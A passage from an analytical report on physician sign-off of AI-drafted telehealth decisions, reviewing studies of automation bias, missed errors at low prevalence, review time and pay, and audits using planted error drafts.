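At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, the AI reviews the clinician's work. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see patients in person and make the decisions. A program called AI Consult checks their notes during the visit. A green mark means it found no problems, a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can choose to open, and a red alert blocks the next step until the clinician acknowledges it.

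Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes a section of the record. A physician in a telehealth service has the same problem if the AI has already told the patient what to expect, which is a practical argument for g-AMIE not discussing diagnosis or treatment during the interview.

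Showing clinicians an alert wasn't enough to change what they did. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as a comparison group whose alerts were hidden. Penda then made the program faster, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they compared with colleagues. Their share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at 40%.

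Over the main study period, independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. But they still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits that ended with a green mark for diagnosis, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits that ended with a green mark for treatment. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

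In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore have a modest benefit, but the trial did not establish one.

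Expert reviewers were more likely to judge the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate and its notes comprehensive, but prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs showed no clear difference. This is discouraging for remote sign-off, because its most direct product is a better note.

The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified 28.4% of the time. Much of the tool's advice may have failed to help patients because clinicians didn't act on all of it.

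AI Consult can still matter a great deal in a single case. A clinical officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home (Michigan Public, 2026). She heard an abnormal sound through a stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A physician reviewing the case remotely could have asked for that examination but not performed it.

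### ScopeAI and the medical assistant

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area*, a medical assistant or community health worker from Akido Labs, a US health care company, meets the patient in person and follows prompts from software called ScopeAI. The software then produces a report with a preliminary diagnosis, a treatment plan and a log of the reasons for its decisions. A licensed provider must approve every recommendation, and one provider can oversee a team of assistants.

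The assistant can notice that a patient looks pale or confused, which a typed interview would miss. But this helps the provider only if it is in the report, so the assistant needs a place to record concerns that the software's questions don't cover.

AB 1979's ban on using AI to guide unlicensed staff through work that requires a license could make this arrangement difficult in California, which does not license medical assistants. Akido could argue that its assistants only collect answers and that the licensed provider makes the diagnosis, but that argument gets weaker the more the prompts resemble a physician's line of questioning.

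Akido is also extending ScopeAI to about 100 clinics. MedTech Spectrum's *Akido Builds AI-Native Health System Across 100 US Clinics* describes software that listens and organizes information for physicians during consultations. Those physicians decide with AI advice, so error rates from their visits wouldn't necessarily apply to visits run by assistants.

### What the reviewer needs in order to decide

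Vedadi and colleagues reported that 12.5% of details were invented or misremembered for g-AMIE, compared with 21% and 14.3% for the human groups. Physicians can't spot these errors by reading the note alone, because they look like the accurate details. Linking each statement to the relevant line of the transcript would let physicians check the important ones without rereading the whole conversation.

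The note should distinguish between "no fever" and "not asked about fever". For the woman with burning urination, a short fixed list covering fever, flank pain, pregnancy and allergies would be enough, with each item marked "yes", "no" or "not asked". Reviewers in the g-AMIE study similarly complained that the patient's history often came as one long paragraph, and asked for bullet points with the symptom checklist kept separate.

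The physician needs a medication history from both the pharmacy record and the patient, with the source of each entry shown. The pharmacy record lists what the patient collected, but she may have stopped taking it. The record also usually omits drugs bought elsewhere, such as ibuprofen from a supermarket. The patient may forget a drug or its dose when she gives her own list. The software should flag any conflict between the two.

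Reviewers often cut g-AMIE's explanations, so longer explanations clearly burden them. One line for each serious alternative diagnosis may be enough, such as "kidney infection: less likely, no fever or flank pain". The physician can check the specific claims in that line. If nobody asked about fever, for example, the "not asked" entry contradicts it. A fluent justification can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, and experiments on automation bias have measured this risk.

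The reviewing physician should have a way to reach the patient. The g-AMIE reviewers wanted to call patients, order tests and send an ambulance. If the only alternative to approval is a full follow-up consultation, a physician with one small question may be tempted to approve. A button that sends the patient a single question, such as whether she has a fever, would remove much of that temptation. The screen should also show her phone number and current location, because an ambulance crew needs an address and the law may require her to be in a particular state. In the Boston study, the clinic canceled one telehealth appointment because the patient was outside Massachusetts.

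### How much of the medical record is enough

In Utah, a dispute over Doctronic's prescription renewals concerns whether the reviewer needs the patient's full medical record in addition to what she says and which drugs she takes. Doctronic relies on Surescripts pharmacy records, and critics want it to consult the records of the patient's regular clinic as well. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) described both sides in a memorandum in May.

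The critics argue that a pharmacy record lists drugs but doesn't show what has happened to the patient. A clinic's record could show failing kidneys, blood pressure that has dropped too low, a recent pregnancy, or that a hospital stopped the drug. It could also show that someone taking an antidepressant has been newly diagnosed with bipolar disorder and may need different treatment. The patient may not mention these things, and the prescription can still look active at the pharmacy.

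However, much ordinary prescribing happens without a full record. Telehealth clinicians often renew drugs for people they have never met, and covering physicians approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review. Utah already lets a pharmacist give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorization. A strict rule would also shut out people with no regular clinic, and about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The memorandum cites an estimate linking missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year.

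The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes that the comparison with other settings is imperfect. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Past test results and trends also matter most in long-term treatment, the kind Doctronic handles.

The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or hold a free telehealth appointment before any renewal, requiring it to offer both and document why a patient declined, and leaving the rules unchanged. It recommended the second option, arguing that Doctronic's list already excluded the drugs for which the record matters most and that a physician was reviewing every renewal in the first phase of the pilot.

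Both arguments are weaker than they look. The reviewing physician sees the same incomplete information as the AI, so she can't notice kidney disease recorded only in another clinic's files. The first phase is also temporary. The same memorandum proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list and requiring recent laboratory results for several drugs still on it. For those drugs, at least, the Office agreed with the critics that a pharmacy record was not enough.

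Those drug-by-drug proposals are better than a single rule for every renewal. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the software would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a brain hemorrhage, interacting painkillers and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would cover only 30 days, and current laboratory results would have to be on file before release. A physician would see the patient at about 90 days and review the case twice a year after that. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can disturb the body's salts, the patient would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days. The AI could never renew a short course of steroids on its own.

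## Why reviewing physicians miss AI errors

Even a careful, well-trained physician can approve the wrong antibiotic with the transcript, the pharmacy record and a well-organized note on her screen. In the August 2026 dermatology experiment that supplied a value for d in the sign-off calculation, AI assistance made physicians more accurate overall but less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong.

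### Right more often, except when the AI is wrong

Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians from 21 countries each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

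With CORA's help, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Splitting the 736 decisions by whether CORA was right shows where the gain came from:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians right before | Physicians right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

Sign-off exists for the cases in the bottom row. On those, the physicians would have done better without seeing CORA's answer.

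Chanda and colleagues used two measures to separate good reliance on AI from bad. *Relative AI reliance* is the percentage of decisions in which a physician switched to the AI's answer when she was wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the percentage in which she kept her own answer when she was right and the AI was wrong. An ideal reviewer scores 100% on both, while a physician who always defers to the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

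Suppose a physician forms her own view of 100 cases before opening the AI's drafts. In 80 cases, she and the AI are both right. In 12, she is wrong and the AI is right, and she switches to the AI's answer in nine, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. In the other eight, she is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her own answer in four, so her relative self-reliance is 50%. Her total rises from 88 correct cases to 93, which looks like a success, but she accepted half of the AI's errors even though her initial view was right in those cases.

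In the experiment, physicians adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. They were clearly using some judgment, since the second figure, called relative self-reliance, would have been near zero if they had simply deferred to the AI.

### Citations and explanations that persuade

The physicians' view of the citations strongly affected that judgment. When CORA was wrong and they saw no support for it in the cited passages, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%). When CORA was wrong but they thought at least one passage supported it, they kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 (35%).

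Trusting a citation was generally reasonable. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But 11 of its 24 wrong answers also appeared to have support. A passage can concern the right disease and drug without establishing that the drug suits the patient. For instance, a guideline recommending nitrofurantoin for bladder infections can't be used to tell whether a woman with burning urination has a bladder infection or a kidney infection.

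The fall from 92% to 35% is based on 48 decisions. The physicians rated the citations themselves after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who already doubted her own choice may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's. Every physician saw citations, so the experiment did not test how they would have treated the same wrong answers without any. Some may also have corrected themselves simply because they looked at the question again.

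Earlier research had already cast doubt on the idea that showing an AI's reasons protects clinicians from its errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in the 2023 study that Bonta cited in support of AB 1979, in which a biased AI made clinicians less accurate. *From model failure to system harm* reports that image-based explanations of the AI's predictions did not significantly protect the 457 clinicians from its wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes another 2023 study, in which physicians agreed with diagnoses more often when an AI-written explanation came with them, even though the explanations contained errors.

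Fluent prose may have a similar effect, but there is less evidence for it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that confident wording worsens automation bias but found no studies that tested this directly.

Polished notes can contain things that never happened. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a note from a recorded consultation. Two of the three recorded physical examinations in their notes for telephone visits. In a typed visit for a suspected bladder infection, the equivalent would be a note reading "no flank tenderness". A physician who stops to think knows that nobody could have pressed on the patient's back, but she may read past the phrase because it appears in the same place in thousands of ordinary notes.

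### Starting from the AI's answer

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. For example, the woman with burning urination might also mention that her back has been a bit sore. A physician who reads this first in the transcript may suspect a kidney infection, but one who has just read "uncomplicated cystitis" at the top of the note may take the soreness for ordinary backache.

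The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment had some protection because they committed to an answer before seeing CORA's. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues without that protection, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

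Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Nearly a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, far more than a company would tolerate in a working product, so the percentages don't apply directly to telehealth review.

Physicians can still benefit from AI when they see its opinion first. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with the AI as either a first or a second opinion than with conventional resources alone.

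### Planted errors and physicians trained in AI

Training might reduce anchoring if physicians anchor because they know too little about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

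Three physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received which advice. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group given sound advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. After adjustment, the differences were 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18 for the leading diagnosis.

The effect could be larger on telehealth reviewers, who can't ignore a draft they have to approve. In the trial, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of the physicians assigned to bad advice probably never read it. Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these physicians, though it may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

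*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases again contained significant errors. Physicians who also saw accuracy ratings and traffic-light warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Both groups received the flawed advice, so the trial doesn't measure how much that advice lowered scores. The result suggests that physicians can find more of these errors than they usually do, and that what else is on the screen affects how carefully they check.

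### Missing facts

Omissions are the most common kind of error in AI-drafted notes, making up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three audits that Fox and colleagues cite. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave feedback on 147 AI summaries of patients' charts and complained of missing or confusing information more often than of invented facts.

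Unlike a false statement, an omission gives the reader nothing to question. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that omissions are particularly hard to identify because the note still reads well without the missing information.

There is strong evidence that AI models have trouble noticing when a note leaves something out. Fox and colleagues paired complete notes with copies in which they had removed, added or changed a single fact, and asked AI models to score both against the transcript. When a fact had been added or changed, the eight versions of the check scored the altered note lower than the original 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact had been removed, they scored the altered note lower only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would have achieved 50%. Making the AI list every fact in the transcript and look for each one in the note worked better, but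 the more sensitive version of this method still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions. A company therefore can't assume that a second AI will find what its physicians overlook.

Physicians may not share the machines' particular weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which researchers planted errors in notes and reviewing physicians caught omissions about as often as other factual errors. This is more direct evidence than the argument that omissions must be harder to see.

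But those physicians were looking for facts that had come up in the consultation. In the bladder infection visit, nobody asked about fever, so the transcript has no line about it for the physician to compare with the note. She has to think of the question herself while reading a note that already offers a diagnosis, a task that the studies of omitted facts did not test.

### One error in several hundred cases

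People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) showed this in a working hospital in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists. Even then, only about 1% of the mammograms in the workflow showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read just the 100 inserted mammograms, half of which showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were ones that all six found in this later session.

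The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. The radiologists in the session knew they were in a study, which could have made them more careful or, since no patient depended on the answer, less careful. However, laboratory experiments with ordinary volunteers fit the same explanation. In one, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when it appeared in 10%, and 30% when it appeared in 1%.

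When problems are rare, people seem mainly to change how they decide doubtful cases. If almost every earlier case was fine, they can sensibly guess that the next one is probably fine, and they also stop searching sooner. This usually saves effort and avoids false alarms. Evans and colleagues found slightly fewer false alarms in the clinic than in the session (20% versus 27%), though the difference could be due to chance.

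Nobody in these experiments was reading AI-drafted notes, so the following numbers are only an illustration. A physician who reviews 100 notes a day, with a serious error in one of every 400, encounters about one such error every four days, or 60 over 240 working days. If she misses 12% of them, about seven reach patients, and if she misses 30%, 18 do. She may never hear about most of those 18, because the patient gets better anyway or goes elsewhere, and with each day that she hears of no errors, she becomes more confident that the drafts are reliable.

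Improving the AI can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. In the sign-off formula, d is likely to fall as p falls, so a company can't keep using an old measurement of d after the software improves.

Extra reviewers may not help if they all have the same expectation. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancer, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more.

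The arithmetic is easier to see with three reviewers. If each has a probability *p* of catching an error and they judge independently, the chance that at least two catch it is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three reviewers judge independently and each has a 30% chance of catching an error, a majority will catch it about 22% of the time, which is worse than one reviewer alone. A majority does better than one reviewer when each reviewer's chance is above 50%. At 30%, letting any single reviewer stop a case would catch about 66% of errors, but it would also cause more false alarms. However, reviewers who have all grown used to good drafts won't judge independently, and they will tend to miss errors in the same cases.

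### Fatigue and hurry

Fatigue is probably part of the problem too, but these experiments barely test it. *Trust or Verify?*, a protocol by Qazi and colleagues, raises the possibility that increasing mental demands make diagnoses worse, but the trial lasted only 75 minutes. Chanda and colleagues expected their 16 questions to take 20 to 30 minutes. Neither is long enough to show how physicians perform in the fifth hour of a review shift.

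There is somewhat better reason to worry about how much effort checking takes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output gets harder to check. If checking the fever history means opening a transcript and scrolling through 40 messages, a busy physician has a stronger incentive to trust the note.

### Physicians who reject good advice

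Physicians also make the opposite error of rejecting correct AI advice. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 decisions in which CORA could have corrected it. They adopted CORA's correct answer 77% of the time when they saw a supporting citation, but only 34% of the time when they did not. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, more often than the physicians were with its help.

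An older trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found even less uptake. Half of the 50 physicians could use a language model as well as their usual resources. They scored 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it (*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*), so the answers from physicians with access lacked most of what it could have contributed.

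Still, people usually perform better with AI than without it. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarizes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. People with AI outperformed people without it in 85% of the studies, though on average the combination did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Bokov and colleagues report that meta-analyses from 2026 also found an average gain for clinicians using language models, but the results varied widely and the risk of bias was substantial.

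Both kinds of mistake matter to a telehealth company. If it pressed its physicians to distrust the AI, they would catch more errors but also spoil more correct outputs, which would raise f. A physician who rejects a correct diagnosis of kidney infection and sends the patient home with a diagnosis of bladder infection harms her as surely as one who approves a bad draft. The company needs physicians who can tell good drafts from bad ones, which is harder to achieve than changing how much they trust the AI in general.

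### From written cases to a paid review queue

Most of these findings come from invented cases or examination questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized simulation of live visits, makes the same point about randomized trials of language models in diagnosis, and it too reported a sign of overreliance. A physician might do better with a real patient, because she could message the patient with questions and would be responsible if her mistake caused harm.

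Other differences between the experiments and telehealth practice make physicians look better at catching errors than they would be at work. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the cases, and CORA was wrong in one decision out of eight, so the participants met errors far more often than a reviewer of a good telehealth system would. None of them had a growing queue of cases or pay that depended on finishing each one. Vignettes can show that competent physicians accept wrong advice under good conditions, but they can't measure what share of errors the same physicians would let through at 60 reviews an hour.

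Studies in real clinics have had mixed results. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians rejected about three-quarters of the wrong readings but accepted the rest, and 10% of cases ended in unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Human review has worked well in some settings. *For the record* cites a study in which it cut clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, a remote reviewer who never met the patient can't remember what the patient said, as a clinician checking a note of her own visit can.

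Physicians don't always copy what an AI writes. In pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that few clinicians used the drafts and nearly all drafts needed editing before they were sent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between physicians' notes written with and without a chatbot's assessment. This is good evidence that physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they caught its mistakes. Editing doesn't guarantee a better result either, since the g-AMIE reviewers' changes lowered the rated quality of more diagnoses than they improved.

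No published study appears to have measured how many wrong AI drafts paid telehealth reviewers approve in a normal working day. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could use their method of inserting known cases as a routine audit. A telehealth company could do the same with AI drafts that contain known errors, provided no planted draft could reach a patient or a pharmacy.

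## Keeping the decision with the physician

California's AB 1979 requires a clinic to take "reasonable steps" to protect its physicians' judgment but doesn't list any. A company that wants to comply, or just wants its reviewers to notice when a patient was never asked about fever, has to choose the steps itself and test whether they work.

### Five conditions for a real decision

A physician makes the decision only if she could have decided differently. That requires five things, and an auditor could check each one using the company's software, schedules and payroll.

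| Condition | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Information | The review screen shows the transcript, the medication history with its sources, and the questions nobody asked |
| Time | The schedule gives her at least as long per case as it takes to read that material |
| Competence | She holds the right license, has treated this kind of complaint herself and still sees patients |
| Authority | She can change the drug, question the patient, arrange an examination or refuse, and nothing goes out until she acts |
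| No penalty | Her pay, shifts and contract don't suffer when she rejects more drafts or takes longer |

A service fails if the physician lacks any one of a good screen, enough time per case, or a way to contact the patient. A physician with 30 seconds per case can't use even an excellent screen, and a physician with ten minutes still can't find out about a fever without contacting the patient.

The last condition is the hardest to check because physicians can feel penalized even when nobody intended it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out that experts who wrongly overrule an AI have to defend their decision, so agreeing with it can seem less risky. A company can reduce this pressure by investigating harmful approvals as thoroughly as harmful rejections. An auditor can also compare the earnings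 and shifts of physicians who reject the most drafts with those of physicians who reject the fewest.

### What three minutes allows

In an eight-hour day, a physician can review 160 cases at three minutes each, or 960 at 30 seconds each. If breaks, messages and handovers take 90 minutes, the numbers fall to 130 and 780.

Suppose the file on the woman with burning urination has the lengths below, and the physician reads four words a second, which is fast for medical text.

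| Part of the file | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| SOAP note | 200 | 50 seconds |
| Draft message to the patient | 80 | 20 seconds |
| Medication history | 40 | 10 seconds |
| Transcript (20 questions and answers) | 400 | 100 seconds |
| Total | 720 | 180 seconds |

In three minutes, the physician can read everything once but has no time to think, edit or ask a question. In 30 seconds, she can read 120 words, or three-fifths of the note. She will probably skip to the diagnosis and the drug, see that the drug suits the diagnosis, and approve both.

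A short checklist at the top of the screen would help even the faster reviewer, since "fever: not asked" takes a second to read. But she wouldn't have time to check an entry of "fever: no" against the transcript. She would also fall behind if she followed up with patients about what she saw, because a two-minute exchange with one patient takes as long as reviewing four others.

Physicians in experiments work much more slowly. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 631 and 688 seconds a case in its two groups. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians in Goh and colleagues' earlier trial took 519 seconds with a language model and 565 without. At those speeds, a physician would finish 42 to 55 cases in eight hours. The cases were harder than a bladder infection and the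 physicians had to write out their reasoning, so these times aren't a target for telehealth. Still, Everett and colleagues treated the last case of a session as unfinished if the physician had spent less than 30 seconds reviewing it.

For a service with 10,000 visits a month, three-minute reviews take about 62 physician-days a month and 30-second reviews take about 10. With 20 working days in a month, that is roughly three full-time physicians or half of one. At $180 an hour for a physician's time, the longer review costs $9 per patient and the shorter one $1.50.

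A *caseload limit* prevents the company from collecting that $7.50 difference by speeding up the queue. It should apply to each hour, since a daily limit would let a physician approve 60 notes in the last half hour of a shift. It also needs to vary with the type of output, because a first prescription takes longer to check than a renewal. When the queue exceeds the limit, the extra cases must go to another physician or wait, so the company needs spare staff at busy times or patients get slower answers. The reading times above are a minimum for each case. To find out how much thinking time to add, a company would have to measure how many errors its physicians catch at different speeds.

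The way physicians are paid can undermine a caseload limit. At $3 per completed review, a physician earns $480 a day if she reads the transcripts and completes 160 cases, and $2,880 if she skips them and completes 960, so reading them costs her $2,400 a day. Hourly pay removes the incentive to skip them, provided it covers the time she spends questioning patients, but the company then pays more for slow reviewers and will want to set some minimum output. A bonus for each correction would also be a mistake, since it would reward physicians for changing drafts that were already right.

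### Recording a view before seeing the AI's

If physicians anchor on the AI's answer, an obvious remedy is to have them write down their own first. Everett and colleagues tested whether the order matters. They gave 70 US-licensed physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training, an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. They randomly assigned the order by session, with up to five physicians in each session.

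In the AI-first group, 27 physicians entered each case into a customized version of GPT-4 and saw its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, read its response, and either kept their answers or revised them. The AI had instructions to analyze the case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's and criticize both. Graders who didn't know where an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

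Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not clearly different from either group that used it. The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, as the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 16.

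Recording a view first therefore didn't improve average performance and may have lowered it. This is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems, because when the AI is usually right, physicians who follow it more closely will score higher on average, and these averages don't separate out the cases in which the AI was wrong. The written cases also included examination findings and test results, so the trial couldn't show which order helps a physician notice that a question was never asked.

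The second opinion also wasn't independent. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 29 cases from each group to see whether the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the AI had been given the physician's answers, but in only 3% when it hadn't. The AI had been repeating physicians' diagnoses despite instructions to ignore their answers at that stage. A telehealth company can easily avoid this because the AI writes its draft before the physician opens the case. The software only has to lock the draft and hide it until the physician has recorded her view.

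Other research doesn't clearly favor hiding the AI's answer. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the case passed from one to the other. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, physicians included the right diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of answers with AI and 37.2% without it. They rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. But GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so physicians failed to use much of its good advice.

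The best reason to record physicians' views before they see the AI's output is that it shows the company how the AI changes their decisions. Everett and colleagues had initial answers from their AI-second group, so they could count the cases in which scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose (52) or fell (12) after physicians used the AI.

Physicians in the AI-second group took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six physicians who hadn't followed the procedure raised it to 92 seconds. An extra minute would add a third to a three-minute review, so a company might ask physicians to record their own view before seeing the AI's in only a random tenth of cases. That would be enough to measure the AI's influence, though it would protect only the patients in that tenth.

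Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, has proposed a more selective approach, in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing AI advice only when they are unsure. The proposal is based on his study of 227 radiologists, described in the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. AI did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average because they gave its advice too little weight. Radiologists and AI worked best together when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. His approach would save time, but a physician who is confident and wrong would never see the advice that could correct her.

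### Counter-evidence and written reasons

A review screen can also show the evidence against the proposed diagnosis. For the woman with burning urination, it might read, "Against uncomplicated cystitis: sore back (message 14). Not asked: fever, pregnancy." This takes about three seconds to read and gives the physician a specific doubt to resolve, rather than just a general duty to be careful.

Everett and colleagues' system similarly listed supporting and conflicting evidence for each diagnosis in a table. Physicians using it improved by 7 to 10 points, compared with 2 points for those using an ordinary chatbot in Goh and colleagues' trial, which used the same cases and scoring. The table may explain part of the larger improvement, but the physicians also had more experience with AI. About 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Qazi and colleagues' warnings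 and accuracy ratings, which raised scores by 7.6 points, are better evidence that a change to the screen can make physicians more critical.

The AI can get the counter-evidence wrong too. In about 10% of the AI-second cases, Everett and colleagues' system left out the comparison. It also told one physician that a patient had a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual cut-off of 100.4 °F. The physician objected and the AI agreed. In the bladder infection visit, the same mistake could change the diagnosis, so the counter-evidence needs links to the transcript just as the note does. A fixed rule, not the language model, should fill in the "not asked" entries. If the software shows trivial objections in every case, physicians will soon learn to skip all objections, including the important ones.

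Software that demands a reason only when a physician rejects a draft makes approval the easier choice. Requiring a written reason for approval too makes approving take some effort. This achieves nothing if the software accepts "agree with plan," so a useful prompt requires a fact from the record, such as the answer to "What makes a kidney infection unlikely?" A physician who can't write "she said no to fever and flank pain" learns that the patient still needs to be asked about them.

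At 30 seconds each, writing reasons for all 160 cases would take 80 minutes, a sixth of the working day, and physicians would start pasting in the same sentence. Writing them for only the riskiest one in 20 cases would take four minutes. Suitable cases include first prescriptions just above the sign-off threshold and cases where the patient's account conflicts with the pharmacy record. This takes little enough time to justify a trial, but a company should check whether physicians catch more errors in the cases that require a reason, because the benefit is plausible but unproven.

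### Planted errors

A company can measure how many errors its physicians catch by planting drafts with known errors in the queue, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones. One draft might omit an allergy that the patient mentioned, another might record "no fever" when the transcript contains no question about fever, and a third might not reflect a newer prescription in the pharmacy record.

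The company also needs to plant some drafts that are known to be correct. A physician who rejects every draft will catch every planted error, and the company can see the harm she does only by testing her on correct drafts. The two kinds of test give the company values for two terms in the sign-off formula: *d*, the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful error, and *f*, the chance that she spoils a correct output.

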